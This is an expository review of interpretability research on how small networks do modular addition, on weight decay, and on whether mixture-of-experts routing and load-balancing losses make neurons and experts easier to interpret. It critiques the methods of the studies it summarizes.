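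The Pizza algorithm averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies on the line through the center and 2, and so does the point halfway between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and the sum of any such pair can be read from the line its midpoint lies on. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 5 and 11, because their average is always the center. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. In one network, a single circle gave 32.8 percent accuracy and three gave 91.4 percent.

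Many networks seemed to use neither algorithm. By a strict test, only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the others arranged them along lines or complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) later argued that the known solutions, despite their differences, are all versions of one method, which combines several partial clues about the answer. For example, if a number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. Each frequency in the networks narrows down the answer in a similar but approximate way.

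Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and disputed that the Clock and the Pizza differ in practice. They trained 703 networks of each design and looked at groups of neurons with the same frequency instead of single neurons. The supposed Clock networks had nearly the same internal geometry as the Pizza networks. So did a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training.

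If they are right, auditors could reuse more of an explanation from one network to the next. But researchers would also have misunderstood an important step in one of the field's most closely studied networks, even though their explanation had passed demanding tests. In each account, the network places numbers on circles and scores answers with cosines, but the accounts differ on how it combines the two inputs.

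### Evidence from language models

Some language models also seem to add numbers using circles. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add two numbers from 0 to 99. All three represented numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle that repeats every 10 numbers, for example, tracks the last digit.

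Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J, one of the three models, uses the helix. They gave it a sum with a different first number, then replaced its activations for that number with the helix's values for the original one. This raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the original activations. The helix worked less well for some other tasks, such as division, and they mention a rival account in which particular neurons apply many narrow rules of thumb. They studied models that were already trained, so their results do not show whether weight decay influenced the algorithm.

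Something like grokking may also happen in large models. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints from the training of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model. On some groups of training texts, the loss stopped falling long before performance on related test questions improved. The delay differed between groups, so the model did not grok all at once. During the delay, the model's computations for different texts became more alike, which could mean it was replacing separate solutions with shared ones. But unlike the small networks, OLMoE saw most of its training text only about once, and Li and colleagues did not vary weight decay.

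Varma and colleagues cite one study that did compare training with and without weight decay. It studied the attention circuit that continues repeated patterns, as in the "Ms. Okafor" example. Without weight decay, the network later replaced this circuit with information stored in its weights, but with it the circuit remained strong. This fits Varma and colleagues' theory, since the circuit works for any repeated pattern.

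Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in language models. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, they trained models with up to 4 billion parameters and different amounts of weight decay. With more weight decay, the gap between the loss on training text and on new text shrank, as expected if weight decay discourages memorizing. Linear probes also became better at detecting a text's topic and sentiment from the model's activations, which might help auditors who use probes.

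Raising the weight decay coefficient λ from low values to 1.0 simplified attention in one respect, roughly halving the number of independent directions that attention heads use to match queries with keys. But at the usual setting of 0.1, the heads still used nearly all the available directions, so ordinary weight decay may do little to simplify attention. Han and colleagues did not extract any circuits, so it is unknown whether more weight decay would make circuits smaller or easier to read.

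More weight decay can also make predictions worse, especially in models trained for a long time. In a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 140 tokens per parameter, raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the loss on new text from 2.61 to 2.71. But models with more weight decay often learned new tasks better during finetuning, which gives developers a reason to use more of it apart from interpretability.

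Weight decay may also remove features that an auditor would want to find. In the toy model that Liu and colleagues used to study superposition, strong weight decay reduced the overlap between features, but mainly because the model kept the common features and dropped the rare ones. The remaining features would be easier to separate, but the model might no longer represent a rare feature that an auditor is looking for.

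## Are neurons inside mixture-of-experts models less mixed?

Unlike weight decay, routing in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model limits how many neurons the model runs for each token, and several studies suggest that it also makes single neurons easier to interpret.

### How routing can reduce interference

If a mixture-of-experts layer runs only one expert at a time, features in different experts cannot interfere with each other inside the layer, because the experts that the router skips produce no output. In a dense layer, by contrast, any feature can cause a false reading on any other.

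The earlier example of two features and one dimension shows both the benefit and the drawback of routing. If each feature is present 10 percent of the time, a dense network that stores them in opposite directions has an expected loss of 0.0033. Suppose instead that a network has two experts with one dimension each, that each expert stores one feature, and that the router picks the expert whose feature is stronger. This network makes an error only when both features are present, because it then misses the weaker one. Its expected loss is 1/6 × 0.1² = 0.0017, half that of the dense network. But a dense network with the same total number of dimensions, two, would store both features perfectly. Routing avoids interference partly by leaving out whatever the skipped experts would have represented.

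Routing in a transformer also can't remove all the interference, because the experts read from and write to the same residual stream, where features from different experts can still overlap.

### A toy model with experts

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, added experts to the toy model of superposition. A router scores the experts from the input x and keeps the best k. Each selected expert e works like a small copy of the original toy network, with its own weights Wᵉ and m dimensions, and the output is the weighted sum of the experts' reconstructions. To measure superposition, they calculated the number of features per dimension:

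(1/k) Σ pₑ‖Wᵉ‖²/m

Here ‖Wᵉ‖² is the sum of the expert's squared weights, and pₑ measures how much the network uses the expert. A fully stored feature adds about 1 to ‖Wᵉ‖² and an ignored one adds 0, so the formula roughly counts stored features. A result above 1 indicates superposition.

The main experiment used 100 equally important features and four networks with the same total number of dimensions.

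| Network | Dimensions per expert | Experts used per input | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | – | – |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 0.25 |

The dense network had the most features per dimension, and networks with more experts had fewer. The MoE networks tended to stop at about one feature per dimension. They also reconstructed the input less accurately, with a loss about 0.03 to 0.08 higher than the dense network's, although the gap shrank with more experts. Liu and colleagues also found that more superposition went with lower loss in their toy networks.

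This experiment hardly changed the active share, so it tests the effect of having more and smaller experts, not of sparser routing. The measure may also exaggerate the trend. Chaudhari and colleagues describe pₑ both as the probability that the network uses an expert and as the expert's average routing weight. The routing weights add up to 1, so if pₑ is the average weight, dividing by k halves the result for 10 experts and cuts it to a fifth for 20. The comparison between the dense network and the one with four experts avoids this problem because k is 1.

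Other experiments did make routing sparser, by running one expert per input and increasing the total number of experts from one to as many as three. Superposition generally fell, and the abrupt switches between ignoring a feature, having it share a dimension and giving it its own dimension became gradual. But each added expert also gave the network more parameters.

Features within an expert were not always separate. When some features mattered more than others, only the important ones had their own dimension, and when all features mattered equally, they all shared dimensions. In networks with ten experts and randomly initialized routers, 461 of 1,000 experts had no feature free of superposition.

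Chaudhari and colleagues call networks with more experts "more monosemantic", by which they mean that the networks have less superposition. They acknowledge that less superposition does not guarantee one feature per neuron. It is also unclear how much superposition matters for neurons in practice, because, as Shi and colleagues note, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition.

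The toy router's task is also easier than a real router's, because it receives the features before any compression. The router in a language model receives the residual stream, where features may already overlap.

### Single neurons in language models

Herbst and colleagues tested neurons directly by probing six dense and six MoE language models for 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX (a typesetting language), 20 elements of code and 10 simple properties of text, such as containing a digit. They scored each probe with F1, which is 1 for a perfect probe and combines the share of a concept's tokens that the probe finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

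The researchers trained probes on every layer of the dense models and on every expert in every layer of the MoE models, then reported the best result for each concept. In most comparisons, they matched models by the number of parameters active per token.

The MoE models did better in all four groups of concepts. The gap was largest when the probe could use only one neuron. A single neuron in an MoE model often detected a concept almost perfectly, while dense models usually needed several.

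Total size does not seem to explain this. OLMoE-1B-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters but uses only 1 billion per token, scored clearly higher than the dense OLMo-7B. MoE models with smaller active shares also tended to score higher. Mixtral-8x7B, with a share of 0.25, scored higher than comparable dense models but noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a share of about 0.06. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing makes neurons less polysemantic and suggest that still sparser models might become fully monosemantic.

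### Could the method explain the difference?

The MoE probes used only tokens that the router had sent to the expert, which can make a mixed neuron seem to respond to only one kind of token. The neuron in the earlier example responds to both LaTeX brackets and the names of rivers. In a test with 2,500 brackets and 2,500 other tokens, 500 of them river names, it would have an F1 score of 0.91 as a bracket detector. If the router sent the expert all the brackets but only 25 of the river names, the same neuron would score 0.995.

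The filter can also raise F1 even if the neuron is no better at detecting the concept. Herbst and colleagues do not report rebalancing the tokens with and without the concept after filtering. A probe that labels every token positive has an F1 of 0.67 on balanced data, but 0.95 if 90 percent of the tokens that reach an expert have the concept.

An auditor may still benefit from the router's filtering, because a neuron's response to river names does no harm if the router never sends river names to that neuron's expert. But this benefit comes from sorting the tokens, not from the neuron having a single meaning, and inneratom-ai got much of the same effect from ordinary clustering.

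Choosing the best result also favors models with many experts, because they offer more chances of a high score.

| Model | Active share | Layers or experts to choose from | Average number of tokens for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 | 5,000 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 256 | 1,250 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 | 625 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.06 | 6,144 | 313 |

Only a quarter of the tokens counted toward the score, so an average expert in Qwen3 had about 78 scored tokens. With so few, some experts will score well by luck, and the best of 6,144 scores is likely to be partly luck. The models with sparser routing in this table also had more experts to choose from and fewer tokens for each, so luck could produce the same ranking as a real effect of sparse routing.

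The models also differ in other ways. OLMoE has half as many layers as OLMo-7B but about three times as many MLP neurons (roughly 1,050,000 compared with 350,000). Extra neurons could reduce mixing even without routing, as they seemed to when Kong and colleagues split neurons without adding parameters. Mixtral and Qwen3 come from different developers, and a Mixtral expert has 14,336 neurons while a Qwen3 expert has 768. Herbst and colleagues also ran Mixtral with its weights rounded to 8 bits.

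Their appendices add more model comparisons but no control for the token filter or for choosing the best of many experts. The only random baseline is for a different measure, how specialized whole experts are. A fairer test would sort a dense model's tokens into groups of similar size, balance them, and give its neurons the same number of chances. Without such a test, the probing results are consistent with cleaner neurons but do not show that routing causes them.

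### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues also tried to explain entire experts, which would give auditors far fewer parts to read. They ran the models on 2 million tokens and looked for passages where an expert had a large effect on the residual stream, measured as the length of the expert's output vector times its routing weight. A language model generated a one-sentence label for each expert from 20 of these passages and the next tokens that the expert made more likely. Another model then used the label to tell 10 further passages for that expert from 10 for other experts in the same layer.

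They labeled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3 and ERNIE, another MoE model. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, and scores were highest for Qwen3, which had the sparsest routing. Many labels described narrow tasks. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and another predicts terms from role-playing games. A Qwen3 expert responds to the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

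The bracket expert shows why Herbst and colleagues describe experts as task specialists. They grouped the vocabulary into 5,000 clusters and compared each expert with the average for its layer, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). The bracket expert scored 0.065 for the tokens it received and 0.349 for the tokens it promoted, so it received a fairly ordinary mix of tokens but promoted a narrow set of outputs.

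A high score does not guarantee that a label is right. The label "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African" scored 0.88, but the expert seemed to recognize recurring letter patterns in names, and one passage that strongly activated it was about the website GuruFocus. Another label, which scored only 0.18, mentioned verbs of achievement, but the expert also handled ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call".

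The labels also describe only the passages where an expert has its largest effects. An average OLMoE expert handled about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens, but the labeling and scoring used only its top 40 passages. Its weaker effects could be more mixed, as they were for neurons in the SoLU models.

To test whether the labels predicted what experts do, Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences for 30 OLMoE experts and estimated how much each expert contributed to the expected next word. In most cases, the expert was among the top eight contributors in its layer. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so an expert may rank in the top eight simply because the router selected it. On sentences written for other experts, the router skipped the expert 80 percent of the time, less than the 87.5 percent expected by chance. Better evidence is that the router consistently selected experts on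 sentences that matched their labels. The test did not switch any experts off, so it does not show how much the model depended on them.

Other researchers doubt that an expert is the right unit to interpret. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) describes experts that respond to unrelated concepts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found neurons for particular subjects inside experts that serve several subjects.

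### Designs built for interpretability

Some researchers have changed the MoE design itself to make its parts easier to interpret. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) builds on the fact that an MoE layer is equivalent to one wide MLP in which all neurons outside the selected experts are zero. The selected experts can still have thousands of active neurons, so the paper's design, MoE-X, uses ReLU neurons, which are often exactly zero, and a router that gives higher scores to experts likely to have few active neurons. To avoid running every expert, the router uses the mean and variance of each expert's weights to estimate the probability that a neuron will be positive.

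Yang and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, where researchers know exactly what the model should keep track of. To compute the coverage score, they find the neuron that best detects each combination of piece and square, such as a white knight on f3, and average those neurons' F1 scores. The reconstruction score measures how accurately the board can be rebuilt using only neurons that are right at least 95 percent of the time when they signal a piece. When a token skips a neuron's expert, both scores count the neuron as zero, whereas Herbst and colleagues filtered out such tokens.

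| Model | Prediction loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Ordinary MoE | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE with ReLU | – | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The ordinary MoE beat a dense model with the same number of active parameters. This is some of the best evidence that routing helps, but the MoE had 16,384 neurons in the layer and the dense model had 4,096, so having more candidate neurons again gave the MoE an advantage on coverage. Most of the further gain in reconstruction came from ReLU, and the special router added little. With ReLU, the dense model's scores fell slightly, to 0.312 and 0.581.

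MoE-X's advantage also depended on copying a trained dense model's weights into the experts before training. When Yang and colleagues trained MoE-X from scratch, it scored 0.398 for coverage and 0.657 for reconstruction. A dense model with extra training scored 0.377 and 0.674, so neither was clearly better. The researchers suggest that each expert learns more slowly because it sees only some of the tokens.

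The smaller MoE-X predicted OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, somewhat worse than an ordinary MoE (a perplexity of 19.42 compared with 18.36), but the larger one predicted it better (14.78 compared with 15.43), so MoE-X seems to lose little accuracy. Automated descriptions of the smaller model's neurons were about as accurate as those of SAE latents from GPT-2. However, MoE-X requires training a dense model first.

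Another approach is to use many more experts. In image classifiers, *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) found that each expert affected fewer classes as the number of experts increased. In *MONET*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) built language models with 262,144 experts per layer. To save memory, they formed the experts by pairing each of 512 first halves with each of 512 second halves, so each half belongs to 512 experts. Auxiliary losses encourage the router to use the halves evenly and to select them with high confidence for each token.

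Park and colleagues tested the experts by removing those that the router used mostly for one subject. Removing the Python experts lowered performance on Python tasks by 30.6 percentage points and performance in five other programming languages by an average of 1.1 points. Removing the 4.1 percent of experts most associated with toxic text lowered the probability of a toxic continuation from 93 to 77 percent on prompts likely to produce one. It did not affect average benchmark scores. These tests show that groups of experts have distinct roles, but not that each expert has only one role.

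Monet loses some accuracy and most of the computational savings that routing usually provides. At 1.4 billion parameters, its better version averaged 47.8 percent on standard benchmarks, compared with 48.4 percent for a dense model of similar size. It also computes all 512 first halves for every token, including halves with a routing weight of zero. In the chess experiment by Yang and colleagues, both versions of Monet scored lower than the dense model on coverage and reconstruction. The researchers suspect that sharing parts prevents the experts from working independently.

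Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) reduced each expert to a single neuron that reads from one direction and writes to another in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*. Their router places tokens and experts in the same 64-dimensional space and selects the experts closest in angle to the token. An auditor can therefore use an expert's position to see which tokens it is likely to receive. Blocking one expert associated with places lowered the probability of geographic words by 23 percent on relevant prompts. Moving tokens toward an expert for words such as "before" and "after" raised the probability of time-related words on 98 percent of 44 prompts.

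The geometric router predicted text slightly worse than a standard one, with a perplexity of 33.93 compared with 32.76. Experts chosen by the standard router could also steer the model, so the geometric router's advantage is that it makes experts easier to find. All these results come from models with at most 84 million parameters.

Ternovtsii and Bilak call their experts "monosemantic by construction", but their own inspection does not support this. They examined the ten words that each of 8,192 experts promoted most. Only about 15 percent of the experts clearly fit one category, while 65 percent were moderately polysemantic. Each expert writes to a single direction, but that direction can combine several meanings. The model used about 1 percent of its experts per token, compared with 6 percent for Qwen3. If sparse routing alone made neurons monosemantic, far more of these experts should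 have had one clear meaning.

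## Does the load-balancing loss prevent experts from specializing?

Auditors would find an MoE model easier to understand if each expert specialized in a distinct kind of input, such as code or medical text. But developers usually train these models with a load-balancing loss, which penalizes the router for using some experts much more than others. If this loss spread every topic over all the experts, no expert could specialize in a topic.

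### Why routers need balancing

Without balancing, a router tends to collapse, sending most tokens to a few experts. Experts that receive more tokens early in training get more updates and improve faster, so the router sends them even more. The other experts learn little but still take up memory.

Uneven routing also leaves hardware idle. Large models often keep their experts on different chips, and a layer finishes only when the busiest chip does. If one chip receives twice the average number of tokens, the layer takes about twice as long as it would with even loads, while the other chips wait.

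*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the same loss is usually used both to prevent collapse and to keep every chip busy, although these goals are not equivalent. Preventing collapse only requires each expert to get enough tokens over the course of training, while keeping every chip busy requires even loads at each step.

### What the loss rewards

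For a batch of tokens and N experts, the usual loss is

N Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of the batch's tokens that the router sends to expert i. If each token uses several experts, fᵢ is the expert's share of all selections. Pᵢ is the probability that the router gives expert i, averaged over the batch, and the sum runs over all N experts. Developers multiply the result by a small weight, often 0.01, and add it to the prediction loss.

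The router either selects an expert or doesn't, so gradient descent cannot adjust fᵢ directly. It can adjust Pᵢ, and it lowers the loss most by reducing the probabilities of the experts with the highest fᵢ.

If a router sends each token to one of four experts with a probability close to 1, fᵢ and Pᵢ are nearly equal. In a batch that contains only code, sending every token to the same expert gives a loss of 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. Spreading the tokens evenly gives 4 × (4 × 1/4 × 1/4) = 1, the lowest value possible for a router like this. The loss therefore penalizes sending all code to one expert.

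A larger batch might contain equal amounts of code, law, medicine and fiction. If each topic goes to its own expert, each expert gets a quarter of the tokens, so the loss is 1 again.

| Routing | Loss, code only | Loss, four equally common topics |
|---|---|---|
| One expert per topic | 4 | 1 |
| Every topic spread over all experts | 1 | 1 |

So in a varied batch, the loss neither rewards nor penalizes specialization by topic. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves more generally that experts can be perfectly balanced and still strongly specialized, because balance limits how much the model uses each expert but not what the expert learns.

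The loss still conflicts somewhat with specialization when topics are not equally common. If code makes up 70 percent of the large batch and law, medicine and fiction make up 10 percent each, assigning one expert to each topic gives a loss of 2.08. Splitting code among three experts and assigning the other topics to the fourth gives a loss of 1.01. An auditor would then find no separate expert for law, medicine or fiction.

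*Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) points out that minimizing the load-balancing loss does not guarantee balanced routing. Suppose a layer has two experts, and the router sends 90 percent of tokens to the first, giving it a probability of only 0.51, and the rest to the second, giving it a probability of 1. The loss is 0.93, lower than the 1 that a confident and perfectly balanced router would get.

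The loss also gives the router no information about which expert suits a token. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) explains that the loss depends only on the router's scores and selections, not on how well a different set of experts would have predicted the text.

### Balancing over small and large batches

The number of tokens that developers balance together matters a great deal. For each weight update, they divide a global batch of text among many chips, and each chip processes its share in small parts called micro-batches. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Demons in the Detail* that most open-source training software computed the balancing loss separately for each micro-batch. In large models, a micro-batch may hold only a few sequences of text, often from one source, so it resembles the batch of code above.

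Qiu and colleagues instead had the chips share their values of fᵢ, so that the loss applied to the global batch. This takes little communication, because each chip sends only one number per expert. They trained models with 3.4, 15 and 43 billion parameters and measured perplexity on new text.

| Total parameters | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 4 | 8.167 |
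| 3.4 billion | 32 | 8.062 |
| 3.4 billion | 512 | 8.038 |
| 15 billion | 16 | 5.778 |
| 15 billion | 512 | 5.603 |
| 43 billion | 8 | 5.862 |
| 43 billion | 128, plus a running count | 5.779 |

When there were too few chips to process the global batch at once, the running count approximated expert use across that batch by carrying totals over from one group of micro-batches to the next.

Global balancing also gave the experts clearer domain preferences. Qiu and colleagues measured how often the router selected each expert for texts from one domain. With micro-batch balancing, the frequencies were similar across domains, and none exceeded 0.15 for code or math. With global balancing, many experts had frequencies above 0.2 for math. Chinese law and Chinese literature shared many of their most-used experts, while code mostly used different ones. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence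 is limited to selection frequencies, and they did not test what the experts computed.

Global balancing helps because it estimates fᵢ from more diverse tokens, rather than because a larger sample makes the estimate less noisy. To separate these two explanations, Qiu and colleagues estimated fᵢ from a random sample of tokens that was as small as a micro-batch but came from the whole global batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full global batch.

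Weakening the micro-batch loss did not have the same effect. The best of three weights gave a perplexity of 8.154, still far above 8.038. In a longer training run, perplexity was 7.383 with narrow balancing throughout and 7.199 with global balancing throughout. Switching from narrow to global balancing a tenth of the way through gave 7.283, only about half of the improvement, which suggests that routing patterns form early in training.

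Specialization reduces hardware efficiency. In the 43-billion-parameter model, global balancing made each training step 5.8 percent slower, mostly because the load was less even at any one moment. Adding a micro-batch loss weighted at 1 percent of the global loss cut the slowdown to 2.6 percent and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

### A test with known topics

Ordinary training text has no agreed division into topics, which makes specialization hard to measure. *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts. The models had 32 experts in a single layer and used four per token, so each language could have four experts of its own.

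They measured specialization by routing purity, which is the share of an expert's tokens that came from its most common language, averaged over all experts. An expert with no language preference would score about 0.125, and one that handled a single language would score 1. They excluded tokens that many languages share, such as digits and punctuation. A second measure, utilization, was highest when all experts received equal numbers of tokens.

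Falke and colleagues trained 98 versions with different balancing methods, strengths and batch sizes. When they balanced each sequence separately, weaker balancing raised purity but lowered utilization. Balancing more sequences together allowed both to be high in the same model. All four balancing methods they compared worked well when the batch was large enough.

Specialization by language also helped prediction. A router forced to send the most recognizable half of the tokens to experts for their language had a lower loss than any router that learned freely. But forcing every token to go to an expert for its language gave the worst loss, so experts that exactly match human categories are not necessarily best for the model.

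Even with global balancing, a limit on the number of tokens per expert can prevent specialization. Some developers impose such a limit to keep hardware evenly loaded, and tokens over the limit skip that layer's experts. With four experts and a limit of 1.5 times the average, each expert could accept at most 375 tokens from a batch of 1,000. If all 1,000 were code and the router sent them to one expert, 625 would skip the layer's experts. In Falke and colleagues' models, the harm from skipping tokens outweighed the benefit of specialization.

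Falke and colleagues also trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on ordinary text. Balancing over 4, 16 or 64 sequences gave the same utilization, about 0.96, but the larger batches led to better predictions, especially on scientific papers and math. They attribute the improvement to better specialization, although they could not measure purity on this text because that requires known topics.

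### Why the router might ignore the topic

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer a mathematical explanation for the effect of small batches. They write the router's input for token t as

hₜ = μ + ξₜ

where μ is a direction that all tokens in the batch share, and ξₜ is what distinguishes token t. The ξₜ average to zero. The router scores expert i as rᵢ·hₜ, where rᵢ is a learned vector, and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax function. If the scores are small, expert i's probability is roughly 1/N plus 1/N times the difference between its score and the average score. Averaging over the batch removes ξₜ and leaves

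Pᵢ ≈ 1/N + (rᵢ·μ − r̄·μ)/N

where r̄ is the average of the vectors rᵢ. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick use a simplified balancing loss, the sum of the squared differences between Pᵢ and 1/N. It is close to zero only if rᵢ·μ is nearly the same for every expert. The shared direction then raises all the scores equally and has no effect on which experts the router selects.

In a batch of code, μ would include whatever marks a token as code, so balancing would train the router to ignore that information. In a varied batch, the topic differs between tokens and is part of ξₜ, so the router can still use it. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that this could explain the results of Qiu and colleagues, but they did not test it by training models with different batch sizes.

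The proof also assumes that the router learns only to balance loads. In real training, the router must help predict text too, so it should reduce the influence of shared directions but not eliminate it. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, fits this prediction. In its deeper layers, the tokens of a sequence became more alike, but the router responded less to what they had in common, and its selections stayed varied.

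Two models trained without a balancing loss, Trinity Mini and Moonlight, did not show this pattern. However, their developers also used a different optimizer, and in Trinity Mini the tokens did not become more alike with depth, so the router had less to suppress. The comparison therefore does not show that the balancing loss caused the difference.

### Balancing without an extra loss

A router can also balance its loads without a balancing loss. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method developed at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each expert has a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when it selects experts. After each batch, the training program lowers the bias of every expert that received more tokens than average and raises the others. Each change is usually 0.001.

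Suppose two experts score 0.60 and 0.58 for a token, and their biases are −0.03 and 0.01. The adjusted scores are 0.57 and 0.59, so the router selects the second expert. It still uses the original score, 0.58, to weight that expert's output. The biases change only which experts the router selects, so they add no gradients that compete with those from the prediction loss.

In a model with 1 billion parameters, this method reached a perplexity of 9.50, compared with 9.56 for a balancing loss. It also balanced the loads better, with the busiest expert in a layer receiving 4 percent more tokens than average instead of 72 percent more. Results for a model with 3 billion parameters were similar.

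The improvement in perplexity may have come from the batch size rather than the method. Wang, Gao and colleagues defined the balancing loss over a single sequence but updated the biases after a whole batch. Qiu and colleagues tested biases in their smallest model and got a perplexity of 8.521 when they balanced four sequences at a time and 8.080 when they balanced 512. The balancing loss did slightly better at both sizes. Falke and colleagues also found little difference between the two methods at the same batch size.

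Biases could still affect how the router represents its input. In the simplified model from Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, a fixed bias could cancel the effect of a constant shared direction, so the router's weights would not have to suppress it. This might be why routers trained with biases did not suppress shared directions, but nobody has tested this while holding the architecture, data and optimizer fixed.

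Recent models use both approaches. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) lists Qwen3 as using a global-batch loss, and DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-VL as using biases. But "global" can be misleading, because *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of balancing that developers often call global, which differ in how many chips and steps they combine. An auditor would therefore need to know which tokens the developers balanced together.

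*Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) deals with collapse and idle hardware separately. It calculates biases from the global batch to keep all experts in use, and adds a signal to the router's gradients to even out the load on each group of chips. This signal could bring back some of the pressure against specialization because it acts on smaller groups of tokens.

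### Rewarding specialization directly

Global balancing and biases allow specialization but do not reward it. *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the balancing loss and adds two others. The first penalizes experts that produce similar outputs for the same token. The second rewards variation in each expert's routing weights across tokens, which encourages more decisive routing.

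In tests on three models with about 16 billion parameters, the two extra losses reduced the overlap between different experts' tokens by up to 45 percent and hardly affected load balance. The combined method scored highest on most of the 11 benchmarks, with relative gains of up to 23.79 percent.

These experiments only finetuned already trained models, using 6,000 examples per benchmark and a method that updates a small set of added weights. They do not show how the losses would affect pretraining, when the experts form. Also, experts with different outputs do not necessarily correspond to topics that people recognize.

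Topic labels can make that correspondence more likely. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) uses them during the original training, with an extra loss that encourages the model to route different topics differently. Models trained this way predicted text better than standard ones, and their advantage on benchmarks grew with model size. The labels divided the text into either 3 or 49 classes, and someone has to decide in advance what those classes are.

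### EMO's expert pools

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) relies on most documents staying on one subject, so it needs no topic labels. For each document, the router averages its probabilities over all the tokens and keeps the experts with the highest averages as a pool. Each token's experts must come from that pool. In a layer with 128 experts, for example, a document might have a pool of 32, from which each token uses eight. The pool size varies randomly between documents so that the model learns to work with pools of many sizes.

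Micro-batch balancing would work against this design. If a document used its 32 experts equally and the router gave the other 96 almost no probability, the balancing loss for that document alone would be about 4 (128 × 32 × (1/32)²), compared with 1 if it used all 128 experts equally. Calculated over many documents with different pools, the loss could still be close to 1. Micro-batch balancing made EMO's training unstable, and global balancing fixed the problem.

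Wang, Bhagia and Min trained EMO and a standard MoE on 1 trillion tokens. Both models had 14 billion parameters and used 1 billion per token. The researchers then removed all but the most relevant experts for a subject, such as math or history, and tested how well each model worked on that subject.

| Experts kept | Drop in score, EMO | Drop in score, standard MoE |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | about 1 point | about 10 points |
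| 12.5 percent | about 3 points | about 15 points |

This is stronger evidence of specialization than selection frequencies, because it shows that the model can do without most of its other experts. The averages leave out a category of miscellaneous questions. In an earlier test on that category, small groups of EMO's experts did worse than small models trained from scratch, as one would expect if each group covers a particular subject.

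The experts also divided up the text differently. Wang, Bhagia and Min grouped tokens with similar routing and had a language model describe the groups. In the standard MoE, typical groups were prepositions, proper names and definite articles, so a document's tokens fell into many groups. EMO's groups included health, news reports and US politics, and most of a document's tokens fell into the same group.

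The paper lists micro-batch balancing as a feature of an older design, so the standard MoE apparently used global balancing too. If so, global balancing did not by itself make the router sort tokens by topic. Qiu and colleagues found domain preferences with global balancing, but a router can favor different experts for math and literature while still sorting tokens mostly by grammar within each domain.

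EMO's specialization came with slightly lower scores on most tests of the complete model.

| Test | Standard MoE | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests, average | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers, average | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Developers may be able to get some of this structure without training a new model from scratch. When Wang, Bhagia and Min introduced document pools only in a final phase of training a standard MoE, the model scored 38.8 on MMLU with a quarter of its experts and 42.3 with all of them, compared with 41.4 and 42.8 for EMO.

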